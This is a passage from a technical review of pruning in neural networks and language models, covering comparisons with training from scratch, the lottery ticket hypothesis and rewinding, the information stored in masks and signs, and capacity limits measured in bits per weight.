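| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 10.55 | 9.15 | 8.60 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 62.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 10.54 | 8.90 | 8.65 |
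| Wanda, unstructured | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 10.66 | 8.37 | 8.57 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 10.47 | 8.44 | 8.59 |

When both networks trained on the same 50 billion tokens, the pruned one was 3.7 to 8.8 points more accurate, depending on the method. This is good evidence that the surviving weights held something useful.

A pruned model can do no better than guessing right after pruning and still be a much better starting point than random values. Before retraining, the Minitron model with narrower layers had a perplexity of about 36,800 and an average accuracy of 33.5%. After retraining, its accuracy reached 66.3%, compared with 59.9% for a model of the same shape trained from random starting values. The advantage might come from general features of language rather than particular facts, and the tests don't separate the two.

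The lead also shrank as both networks trained on more text. For the Minitron model with fewer layers, it was 10.9 points after 10 billion tokens, 3.7 after 50 billion and 0.8 after 500 billion. FLAP's lead fell from 16.4 to 3.8 points over the same range. With enough data, the networks trained from scratch therefore made up most of the advantage that the pruned networks got from their inherited weights.

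### Less to inherit at high sparsity

Xu and colleagues also pruned more heavily with the two Minitron methods, still retraining on 50 billion tokens. In each pair below, the first number is the average accuracy of the network trained from scratch, and the second is that of the pruned and retrained network.

| Weights removed | Fewer layers | Lead of pruning | Narrower layers | Lead of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
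| 50% | 60.7 / 64.4 | 3.7 | 59.9 / 66.3 | 6.4 |
| 62.5% | 55.2 / 56.4 | 1.2 | 56.9 / 64.9 | 8.0 |
| 75% | 51.0 / 51.7 | 0.7 | 56.0 / 61.0 | 5.0 |
| 81.3% | 48.3 / 48.1 | −0.2 | 54.2 / 59.3 | 5.1 |

They conclude that the advantage of pruning nearly disappears at the highest level, 81.3%, but this is true only of the models that had layers removed, which kept 2 of the original 32. Those two layers had learned to work with the other 30, so it isn't surprising that their weights were no better than random ones. The narrow models kept all 32 layers and still beat the same networks trained from scratch by about five points.

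However, the narrow model with 62.5% of its weights removed had a lower perplexity after retraining (about 8.6) than the one with 50% removed (9.01). A model with 1.4 billion fewer weights shouldn't do better when the parent and the amount of retraining are the same. Something else may have differed between the runs, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

### Does only fine-grained pruning keep its lead?

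The runs on 250 billion tokens test whether training on more text can make up for everything a pruned network keeps from the original. Xu and colleagues conclude that it can for structured pruning, but that finer pruning transfers knowledge that extra text can't fully supply.

Their results are more mixed. The random networks caught up with both Minitron models, but FLAP and Sheared LLaMA stayed ahead of theirs in both accuracy and perplexity. SparseGPT with 2:4 sparsity, which prunes much more finely, fell behind its random network on both measures. Wanda with 2:4 sparsity was ahead in accuracy and behind in perplexity. Unstructured pruning was the only type whose methods all beat their random networks on both measures.

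Many of these accuracy differences are too small to rely on. The four sparse networks trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens differed only in which half of their weights was missing, yet their averages ranged from 66.2% to 67.2%. Most of the pruned models' leads are no larger than that 1-point range. Some leads also come mostly from one test. Without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, FLAP's lead shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.3. Without OpenBookQA, Sheared LLaMA's shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1. The two unstructured models' leads are more convincing because they hold on six or seven of the eight tests.

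Poor training of sparse networks doesn't obviously explain those leads. When trained from random values on 50 billion tokens, the sparse networks scored 61.5% to 62.1%, better than any of the structured ones. Fixed masks may seriously hinder training at 95% sparsity but not much at 50%.

### Equal text is not equal computation

A smaller network needs less computation for each token, so giving it the same amount of text gives it less training in another sense. With the estimate of 6 × weights × tokens, the costs for structured pruning are:

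| Stage | Weights | Tokens | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | 8.0 billion | 200 billion | $9.6 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Retraining after pruning | 4.5 billion | 50 billion | $1.35 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Whole pruning route | – | 250 billion | $10.95 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Training from scratch | 4.5 billion | 250 billion | $6.75 \times 10^{21}$ |

The structured networks trained from scratch therefore got only about 62% of the pruning route's computation, and would have needed about 406 billion tokens to match it. The sparse networks had no such disadvantage, because multiplying by zero takes as long as any other multiplication on the hardware Xu and colleagues used. Training on the same amount of text therefore took roughly the same computing time.

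In the longer runs, the small network is trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens, which takes about 23% more computation than the pruning route. The table compares perplexities.

| Method | Pruned, retrained on 50B | Scratch, 250B | Scratch, 500B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, fewer layers | 9.41 | 9.01 | 8.46 |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 9.01 | 8.69 | 8.15 |
| FLAP | 7.97 | 8.82 | 8.28 |
| Sheared LLaMA | 8.63 | 8.85 | 8.30 |

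Sheared LLaMA loses its lead, because interpolating between the two scratch runs suggests that the randomly initialized network would have a perplexity of about 8.5 at 406 billion tokens, better than the pruned model's 8.63. FLAP still has a lower perplexity than even the 500-billion-token scratch run, but it is no longer more accurate. Equal computation therefore brings the results, except FLAP's, closer to Xu and colleagues' conclusion about structured pruning.

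These totals matter less to someone who can download a parent for free. Xu and colleagues also pruned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which had been trained on far more than the 200 billion tokens used for their own parent. After they narrowed its layers and retrained it on 50 billion tokens, its perplexity was 7.47. A network of the same shape trained from scratch on ten times as many tokens reached only 8.15. Removing layers from Meta's model instead gave 8.61, slightly worse than the 8.46 from the long scratch run for that shape. A strong parent can save hundreds of billions of tokens of training, but only if the pruning method preserves enough of it.

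Xu and colleagues tested one architecture and one collection of training text, and they didn't repeat runs with the text in a different order. They also didn't test distillation, the usual way to retrain Minitron models, in which the pruned network learns from its parent's outputs. Distillation could help structured pruning keep its lead. But a randomly initialized network can learn from the same parent, so a fair test would use distillation for both. Otherwise, the pruned network might do better because of distillation and not because of the weights it inherited.

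## What do lottery tickets show about where the knowledge lies?

An engineer who trains a pruned network from new random values discards both the trained values of the surviving weights and the random values those weights had before training. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) discarded only the trained values. They pruned a trained network, reset each surviving weight to its original random value, and trained the small network again. It often did as well as the full network.

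### A small network inside the large one

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network with random weights already contains a much smaller subnetwork that could match it if trained alone. Suppose the full network starts from random values $\theta_0$ and reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples after $j$ steps, with test accuracy $a$. A subnetwork with mask $m$ starts from $m \odot \theta_0$ and reaches its own lowest loss after $j'$ steps, with accuracy $a'$. The hypothesis is that some mask exists for which

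$$j' \le j, \qquad a' \ge a, \qquad \|m\|_0 \ll |\theta|$$

where $\|m\|_0$ is the number of weights kept and $|\theta|$ is the total. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because its random starting values happened to suit it. They look for one as follows:

1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest surviving weights, typically 20% of them, and record the mask.
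4. Reset the other weights to their saved values.
5. Repeat from step 2, keeping the deleted weights at zero, until the network is small enough. Then train it one last time.

Fifteen rounds of pruning leave 3.5% of the weights but require training the network sixteen times. The procedure is useful for studying small networks, but the repeated training makes it an inefficient way to produce them.

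Frankle and Carbin tried it on a simple network for handwritten digits (LeNet-300-100) and three small image classifiers. The table compares each ticket's accuracy with the full network's, each measured when its loss on held-out images was lowest.

| Network | Data | Weights | Largest gain in accuracy | Weights left at that point | Matches the full network down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | MNIST | 266,000 | 0.3 points | 13.5% | 3.6% |
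| Conv-2 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | 3.4 points | 4.6% | about 2% |
| Conv-4 | CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | 3.5 points | 11.1% | about 2% |
| Conv-6 | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 3.3 points | 26.4% | about 2% |

The gains probably come from less overfitting, since nearly all of the networks, large and small, eventually classified every training image correctly.

To test whether the starting values mattered, the researchers kept each ticket's mask and drew new random values for its weights. With 21% of LeNet's weights left, the network with new values was half a percentage point less accurate than the ticket and took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss. Its accuracy fell below the full network's at about that size, while the ticket's did so only when about 3% of the weights were left.

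Together with fine-tuning and random pruning, this gives four small networks that differ in what they inherit:

| Network | Mask | Values before retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | From pruning | Trained |
| Winning ticket | From pruning | The parent's original random values |
| Reinitialized ticket | From pruning | New random values |
| Randomly pruned | Random | The parent's original random values |

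The ticket beats the reinitialized network, so the mask alone doesn't explain its success. It also matches the full network without starting from trained values, so it doesn't need them if it can go through all the training data again. Its advantage comes from combining the mask with the starting values that produced that mask.

Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in a winning ticket moved further during training than the other weights did, so they hadn't simply started close to their trained values. Their starting values made learning easier but didn't already contain the solution.

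Frankle and Carbin also conjecture, but didn't test, that training a large network may work because it finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and a larger network has many more candidates. A network with 20 weights has about 185,000 subnetworks that keep half of the weights, and one with 40 weights has about 138 billion.

### Larger training steps remove the advantage

Liu and colleagues, whose comparisons with training from scratch had cast doubt on the value of inherited weights, also tested lottery tickets. They pruned individual weights from two larger networks in one step, then trained each subnetwork from either its original starting values or new ones, at two initial learning rates. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

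| Network and sparsity | Original start, rate 0.1 | New start, rate 0.1 | Original start, rate 0.01 | New start, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 80% | 93.74 | 93.72 | 92.75 | 92.07 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 93.18 | 93.05 | 92.58 | 91.83 |
| ResNet-50, 80% | 91.83 | 91.69 | 90.92 | 89.71 |
| ResNet-50, 95% | 88.75 | 88.59 | 87.76 | 87.20 |

At the small learning rate, starting from the original values was better than starting from new random ones by 0.6 to 1.2 points. At the larger rate, which is the usual choice for these networks, the advantage was too small to matter. The larger rate also gave better results overall, so new random values at the larger rate beat the original values at the small rate in every row.

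Liu and colleagues suggest that small steps leave the trained weights fairly close to their starting values, so those values still matter at the end. Frankle and Carbin had also failed to find winning tickets in VGG-19 at a learning rate of 0.1, where the original starting values did no better than new ones. But when they raised the rate gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps, tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights matched the full network. The failure therefore seemed to come from large steps at the very beginning of training.

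### Resetting to a slightly later point

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) therefore tried a different reset in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, returning the surviving weights to their values from shortly after the start of training. Renda and colleagues later compared this method, called weight rewinding, with fine-tuning.

To decide how late the reset had to be, they measured when the outcome of training stops depending on chance. Networks see their training images in a random order, with random changes such as flips and crops. The researchers took a network at some step, made two copies, and finished training each with different randomness. Then they mixed the two sets of trained weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, in varying proportions and measured the error $\mathcal{E}$ of each mixture. The error barrier is

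$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \mathcal{E}\bigl(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\bigr) - \frac{\mathcal{E}(W_1) + \mathcal{E}(W_2)}{2}$$

If both copies have an error of 8% and the worst mixture has 9%, the barrier is one percentage point. A barrier near zero means that the copies are linearly mode connected, so the error barely rises along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. Frankle and colleagues call the starting network stable if the barrier is below two points.

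Of the full networks, only the small digit classifier was stable before training. For the others, mixing the two copies could raise the error to the level of random guessing. All of them became stable early in training, and the heavily pruned subnetworks did so at the same point or sooner. The table shows how much of the training had passed by then. (Inception-v3 is another large image classifier.)

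| Network | Data | Full network | Pruned subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |

The subnetworks began to match the full networks' accuracy at almost the same points at which they became stable. When reset to its initial weights, the pruned ResNet-50 reached 73.7%, hardly better than the 73.4% it reached from new random weights and well below the full network's 76.1%. When reset to its weights from about the fifth epoch or later, it matched the full network. Stability and accuracy also appeared together in VGG-16 with 1.5% of its weights left. With the usual learning rate schedule, it was unstable and reached 90.9% from its original initial weights, compared with 91.0% from new random ones. When the learning rate rose gradually, it was stable and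 reached 93.2% from the original weights, compared with 90.7% from new ones.

These results answer Liu and colleagues' objection, but they also weaken the hypothesis. In larger networks trained in the usual way, the researchers found no winning tickets among the original random values. They found such subnetworks only after the full network had learned something, so a small amount of training was needed first. Frankle and colleagues therefore call these subnetworks "matching" instead of winning tickets.

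The choice of mask also matters only at some sparsities. In VGG-16, even randomly pruned subnetworks matched the full network while more than 16.8% of the weights remained. Between 16.8% and 1.2%, only carefully pruned subnetworks matched it, and below 1.2% none did. In ResNet-20, random pruning stopped working when 80% of the weights remained, and careful pruning when 13.4% remained. This helps explain why VGG-16 did so well from new random values at 80% sparsity, since the 20% of weights it still had were enough for even a random mask to work.

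The contributions of the mask and the starting values seem to vary between networks. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) repeated the train-prune-reset loop on CIFAR-10 with Bayesian versions of two convolutional networks and a small vision Transformer. In a Bayesian network, each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number. Tickets with a tenth of the weights almost always matched the full network, but the three networks relied on the mask and the starting values to different degrees.

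### Tickets relearn the solution they came from

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, found that a ticket returns to the solution that pruning had already found, although a ticket that succeeds because its weights are well placed could in principle learn a good solution of its own. They compared tickets with the pruned networks that had supplied their masks, using a digit classifier at 95% sparsity and ResNet-50 at 80%. The ResNet-50 tickets started with weight values from early in training.

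After training, the ResNet-50 tickets' weights were five times closer to the pruned network's weights than were those of networks with the same mask and new random values. An error barrier separated the pruned network from the networks with new values, but not from the tickets.

The predictions were similar too. In the table, disagreement is the share of test images that a network classified differently from the original pruned network.

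| Trained network | Digits: accuracy | Digits: disagreement | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 98.52% | 0.9% | 75.73% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, new random values | 97.04% | 2.8% | 71.16% | 20.3% |
| Other pruned networks, from different starts | 98.30% | 2.0% | 75.65% | 16.2% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because its networks are about as accurate as the tickets. On ImageNet, they disagreed with the original pruned network on 16.2% of images, compared with 9.4% for the tickets. Most of that 9.4% is ordinary variation between training runs, since two tickets trained separately disagreed with each other on 8.9%. A ticket therefore learns largely the same function as the pruned network, including many of its mistakes.

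Combining the predictions of several networks shows the same thing, because it helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Combining five ResNet-50 tickets raised accuracy by 0.5 points over a single ticket, while combining five pruned networks from different starts raised it by 2.2 points.

A ticket has lost nearly all its trained values, so it has to relearn what it knows from the data. But its mask and early values largely determine which solution it relearns. Evci and colleagues conclude that we can learn little from tickets about how to train sparse networks in general, because someone has to find the pruned solution first. Their explanation also fits Renda and colleagues' finding that learning-rate rewinding works slightly better than weight rewinding, since there is little reason to move the weights away from a region if they would return to it anyway.

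### What the mask conveys

A mask limits which networks training can reach. In a network with three weights, each setting of the weights is a point in three-dimensional space, and fixing the third weight at zero leaves only the points on a plane. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, argue that a good mask picks out a plane (or its equivalent in many dimensions) that passes through the region of good networks around the current solution. Training the small network can then find a point on the plane that lies in that region.

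They tested this on three ResNets by comparing the solutions from successive rounds of pruning. Beyond the mildest sparsities, the pruned network matched the full one only when no error barrier separated it from the previous round's solution. When pruning went too far and accuracy fell, a barrier appeared.

Surprisingly, a mask taken from the end of training still helps a network that has been reset to an early point. Paul and colleagues trace this to the stability found by Frankle and colleagues. If the reset point is late enough, deleting the weights shifts the network, but training still leads it to the same region. Training also led to the same region after a random shift of the same size.

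Solutions can still drift a long way over many rounds of pruning. On ImageNet, each round's solution was connected to the next, but a barrier separated the first from the last. A very sparse ticket may therefore reach a different solution from the full parent's, even though it closely matches the pruned network from the round before.

### How much can go in one round

The same picture explains why removing weights in stages works better than removing them all at once. Pruning moves the network a distance $R$ from its trained solution, and retraining the remaining weights has to bring it back to the region of low error. This is easier if the region is wide, meaning the weights can change a lot before the error rises noticeably.

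Paul and colleagues treat the error as a bowl around the solution. Let $\lambda_i$ be its curvature in direction $i$ and $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable rise in error. The good region then extends a distance $r_i = \sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_i}$ in that direction. A random plane of dimension $d$ is likely to meet the region if

$$d > D - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{r_i^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of weights before the cut. Removing a fraction $f$ leaves $d = (1-f)D$, so the condition becomes

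$$f < \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{r_i^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}$$

The largest fraction of weights that can safely be cut is the average of these terms. If the region extends a distance $R$ in half of the directions and $R/10$ in the other half, the terms are 0.5 and about 0.01, so pruning can safely remove about 25% of the weights. If the region were half as wide in every direction, the limit would fall to 10%. A larger cut also moves the network further, which raises $R$ and lowers the limit.

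The ResNets behaved much as this predicts. The region narrowed as they lost weights, so later cuts had to be smaller. The formula was accurate for random pruning, but magnitude pruning could remove slightly more weights than the formula allows, because small weights tend to lie in directions where the error rises slowly. Paul and colleagues reached the same sparsity on CIFAR-100 in 7 rounds instead of 11 by adjusting the size of each cut.

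They also found a reason fine-tuning between rounds works less well than either form of rewinding. Each cut removes the smallest weights. Both rewinding methods then produced new small weights, which the next round could remove with little harm, but fine-tuning at a low learning rate produced fewer of them. The next cut therefore had to remove larger weights, which moved the network further from its solution.

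### How many bits fit in a mask

A mask contains only ones and zeros, but it can hold a lot of information. If a network has $n$ weights and the mask keeps a fraction $p$ of them, the number of possible masks is $\binom{n}{pn}$. Identifying one of $N$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits, and for a large network this comes to about

$$n\,\bigl[-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]$$

At 90% sparsity, $p = 0.1$ and the bracket is $0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47$ bits per original weight. Only one weight in ten remains, so that is 4.7 bits per remaining weight.

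| Sparsity | Bits per original weight | Bits per surviving weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8.1 |

A mask that removes 90% of LeNet-300-100's 266,000 weights can hold at most about 125,000 bits of information, or 16 kilobytes. The actual amount may be lower, because much of the mask may be arbitrary. If one mask in a thousand worked equally well, specifying a good one would take only about ten bits.

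A mask over whole channels can hold far less information than a mask over individual weights. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels, so a list of which ones to keep holds at most 4,224 bits. A mask over its 14.7 million individual weights can hold about 6.9 million bits at 90% sparsity. This may be one reason why reusing the original initial weights never helped in Liu and colleagues' experiments with structured pruning, because choosing among so few units can't select very precisely among the initial values.

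The calculation also affects how to interpret comparisons with networks trained from scratch. Gale and colleagues gave their networks new random values but kept the masks from pruning, so these networks may still have retained something from the original ones.

### Good networks without any training of weights

A mask can make a network more accurate without any change to the weights it keeps. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) applied masks to networks with random, untrained weights. Without a mask, such a network classifies about 10% of handwritten digits correctly. With a mask that kept the weights that would have been largest after training, it classified nearly 40% correctly.

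"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" compares applying a mask to training. Magnitude pruning mostly deletes weights that were shrinking during training, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction. The paper tested this idea by freezing deleted weights at their starting values instead of zero, and the networks usually did worse. Freezing deleted weights at zero only if they had been shrinking, and at their starting values otherwise, worked as well as ordinary pruning, and better at high sparsity.

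Zhou and colleagues then looked for better masks, which they call supermasks. One simple rule keeps weights that are large after training and have the same sign as they did at the start. They also trained masks directly, using gradient descent to decide which weights to keep while the weights stayed fixed. The table gives the best accuracy from each approach.

| Network | Simple rule | Trained mask | Ordinary training |
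|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Conv-2 | 37.4% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Conv-4 | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Conv-6 | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

The random weights had never been adjusted to the data, so whatever these networks had learned was in the mask. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) extends the result to ImageNet, where a subnetwork of an untrained Wide ResNet-50 is smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matches its accuracy.

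Malach and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under mild conditions, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that closely approximates any given smaller network. This is possible because a large supply of random values probably includes one close to the value needed. With 100 values drawn evenly between −1 and 1, the chance that at least one lies within 0.05 of a target such as 0.3 is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. A mask can keep that value and delete the other 99. Choosing one of 100 values takes 6.6 bits, so the choice encodes a moderately precise weight, but the random network must be much larger than the network it is meant to approximate.

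Selection can also work without deleting connections. *Slot Machines* (2021) gives each connection a few fixed random values and trains the network only to choose among them. On handwritten digits, LeNet-300-100 reached 97.0% accuracy with two values per connection, a choice that stores one bit, and 98.2% with eight, which stores three bits.

A random network contains useful subnetworks in roughly the way that a box of letter tiles contains a sentence. The information about how to recognise digits lies in the choice of subnetwork, which depends on the training data. These experiments therefore don't show that the random network already contained this information.

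The same effect appears in a network small enough to inspect in detail. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained tiny networks to evaluate logical formulas, such as whether all four inputs in any of several groups are on. In one run, the full network had an accuracy of 0.978. The researchers then kept the largest quarter of the weights in one layer:

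| Values of the kept weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained | 0.725 |
| Original random | 0.856 |
| Original random, then retrained | 0.963 |

The mask worked better on the random values than on the trained ones, probably because the trained weights had adapted to the weights it removed. In these toy networks, the retrained ticket also recovered the full network's ability to detect many groups of inputs, but often with different neurons.

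### How much lies in the signs

The exact starting values may matter less than whether they are positive or negative. Zhou and colleagues replaced the starting values of their tickets in three ways: with new random values, the old values shuffled, or a single constant size in each layer. All three versions did worse than the original tickets. But when the new values kept the original signs, all three improved, and the constants worked as well as the original values.

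The experiments suggest that training can easily change a weight's size but has trouble moving it through zero to the opposite sign. The original signs are random, so they contain no knowledge of the task by themselves, but they help because the mask was chosen to go with them. The experiments used only small networks, and Evci and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which any change that leaves a ticket in the same region of good networks should be harmless. Changing the weights' sizes while keeping their signs may be one such change.

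Learning-rate rewinding seems to overcome the problem with signs. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, found that networks retrained this way can flip signs early and tolerate disturbances to them. The method could therefore work with many different masks, including random ones. For a simplified network with one hidden neuron, they proved that the method succeeds in more cases than resetting the weights to their original values, because it can escape bad starting signs.

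In that method, the final signs result from training, so they can carry knowledge. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) proposes that a mask and these trained signs are enough to give any randomly initialized network the subnetwork's ability to generalize. Each sign adds one bit, so at 90% sparsity the mask and signs together hold at most 5.7 bits per surviving weight, compared with the 16 or 32 bits often used to store a weight. But the parameters that rescale signals between layers are nearly always positive after training, so their signs carry almost no information about their learned values.

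### Why a random 1% of a language model can be enough

A more recent result resembles a much stronger version of the hypothesis. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on answers that a program could check. They updated only a random 1% of the weights. On school mathematics and a name-sorting task, nearly all of the 20 random choices matched or beat training every weight, though any two shared almost no weights.

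However, Adewuyi and colleagues kept the other 99% of the weights frozen at their pretrained values, and the model used all of them for every answer. In a lottery ticket, the other weights are zero, so the subnetwork has to produce its answers without them. Adewuyi and colleagues also use "sparsity" to mean the share of weights that don't change, rather than the share removed.

Unlike a mask from pruning, the random choice of which weights to train contains no information about the task. Training randomly chosen weights works because the model needs only a small adjustment. In the smaller model, the gradients on the sorting task varied mostly along about 44 directions, and Adewuyi and colleagues argue that almost any large enough set of weights can produce the necessary changes. Performance dropped sharply when they trained only 0.01% of the weights, or about 49,000 in the smaller model.

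This is closer to Zimmer and colleagues' repair of pruned models through their biases than to a lottery ticket. It suggests that the pretrained model already had most of the abilities it needed, but not that 1% of its weights could hold them. Deleting the other weights would do far more harm than freezing them, since even the ETAPS models, which kept a tenth of their weights, still performed much worse than the unpruned originals after retraining.

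## When is the remaining network too small to hold what the parent knew?

A pruned network that stays worse than its parent may need better retraining, or it may have too few weights. Which of these matters depends on whether a good result means that the pruned network does as well as its parent or only as well as any network of its own size.

Xu and colleagues removed layers from a model with 8 billion weights until about 1.5 billion were left. After retraining, it did about as well as a model of the same shape trained from scratch on the same text, so by the looser definition it was a reasonable result for that amount of training. But its average accuracy was only 48.1%, compared with 64.4% after a cut to 4.5 billion weights, so it was almost certainly far below its parent.

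Under the strict definition, simple arithmetic can sometimes show that no retraining will be enough.

### A limit from counting

Suppose a network has $M$ weights of $b$ bits each. The network then has at most $2^{bM}$ different settings. There are $2^K$ different sets of facts that take $K$ bits to write down, and the network needs a separate setting for each, so $K$ can't exceed $bM$. For 16-bit weights the limit is 16 bits per weight. Trained networks hold far less, so researchers measure $c$, the number of bits per weight that a network learns in training.

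If the parent has $N$ weights and holds $K$ bits, pruning it to sparsity $s$ leaves $(1-s)N$ weights. Full recovery is impossible once

$$c\,(1-s)\,N < K, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad s > 1 - \frac{K}{cN}$$

The fraction $K/(cN)$ measures how full the parent is. A parent that is 30% full could in principle lose 70% of its weights and still have room for everything it had learned, while a full parent cannot lose any. The inequality can only rule recovery out, because a network with enough room may still fail to recover.

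### How many bits fit in a weight

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured $c$ with biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random, so a model couldn't infer them from anything else. Together these details contain 47.6 bits per person.

To find how many of those bits a model had learned, they used its loss on only the words that state the facts. There are 200 possible birth cities, for example, so naming one takes 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1/4 is still missing 2 bits, so it has stored 5.6. They added up the stored bits for all the people and the bits needed to know which names were in the data, then divided the total by the number of weights.

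In models with 1 million to 500 million weights, peak storage was slightly above 2 bits per weight after each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and no model exceeded 2.3 bits per weight. After only 100 appearances, the peak was about 1 bit per weight.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models can store by training them on strings of 64 random tokens. Each token was drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits. If a trained model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/2, encoding that token with the model's help takes only 1 bit, so the model has stored the other 10. As the researchers added more strings, the total stored by each model rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as its capacity. The average was 3.5 bits per weight for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 for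 those trained with 32-bit numbers, so 16 extra bits of precision per weight added only about 0.3 bits of capacity.

Both methods convert a model's loss into bits, so the difference between 2 and 3.5 probably comes from the data and the training. A model trained on biographies has to use some of its weights for the wording of the sentences, which doesn't count as knowledge, whereas everything a model memorizes from random strings is counted.

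Morris and colleagues also repeated their data much more than Allen-Zhu and Li did. A model with 6.9 million weights reaches capacity at about 36,000 strings, and a training run as long as theirs would show it each string over 50,000 times. However, Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that showing a model each fact more than 1,000 times would add much. Their figure of 2 bits per weight is the better guide for pruned language models, because it measures facts that a model can use to answer questions.

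Neither figure applies to every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and a different family of small transformers, and found only about 0.8 bits per weight.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) question whether capacity is proportional to the number of weights. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", showing each fact up to 40,000 times and searching extensively for the best training settings. The width needed for perfect recall grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

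The limit from counting still applies to this result, because the paper's measure of network size leaves out the embedding table. That table has a separate row of numbers for every entity and relation, and it grew along with the facts. Since the rest of the network grew so slowly, most of the information in a large enough set of facts must be in that table.

Kajitsuka and Sato proved that a transformer can memorize N facts with roughly √N weights. By that rule, a thousand weights could hold a million yes-or-no facts, but each weight would have to store 1,000 bits on average, far more than the 16 or 32 bits real weights have.

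### An 8-billion-weight parent cut to 1.5 billion

The table applies the inequality to a cut the size of Xu and colleagues' heaviest one, taking $c = 2$.

| | Parent full | Parent half full |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the parent | 16 billion bits | 8 billion bits |
| Room in 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion bits | 3 billion bits |
| Largest share of the facts that fits | 19% | 38% |
| Highest sparsity with room for all of them | 0% | 50% |

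Even if the parent uses only half of its capacity, the pruned model must lose more than 60% of the information the parent stored. Everything would fit only if the parent used at most 19% of its capacity.

Using 3.5 bits per weight would leave the percentages unchanged, because the capacities of both networks would rise by the same factor. The percentages would change if the two networks stored different amounts per weight. For example, if the pruned model had to relearn all its facts from only 100 appearances each, it might store about 1 bit per weight, which would halve the percentages.

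It's hard to tell how much of its capacity a real parent uses. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, so a parent of that size trained only on those would have some capacity left. But language models also learn from web pages, which contain many more facts.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers some evidence that models have little spare room for facts. Li asked language models 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. If models with 8 billion weights had plenty of free space, larger models trained on similar text shouldn't know so much more. But larger models also memorize faster, so some of their advantage may come from learning rare facts after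 seeing them fewer times.

### What the inequality leaves out

$K$ is easy to calculate for a list of unrelated facts, but not for a skill. A method for adding numbers can answer more questions than any list of sums, and it may take far fewer bits. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to learn patterns that many passages share. Basareh and colleagues found that regularities in the facts also save space. If a relation such as "is married to" always holds in both directions, a model needs to learn only one direction for each pair.

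So a pruned network might have enough room for the parent's skills but not for its facts. Li's comparison of older and newer models supports this. By one widely cited estimate, the number of weights needed for a given level of general ability halves about every 3.5 months. If factual recall had improved at the same pace, Li's scores for models of a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Better training methods have evidently reduced the number of weights needed for skills, but not for obscure facts.

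The inequality also uses only the network's total capacity, but some parts may be fuller than others. If pruning removes a full layer and leaves half-empty ones, the remaining network may have enough capacity, but the facts stored in the removed layer are lost until retraining supplies them again.

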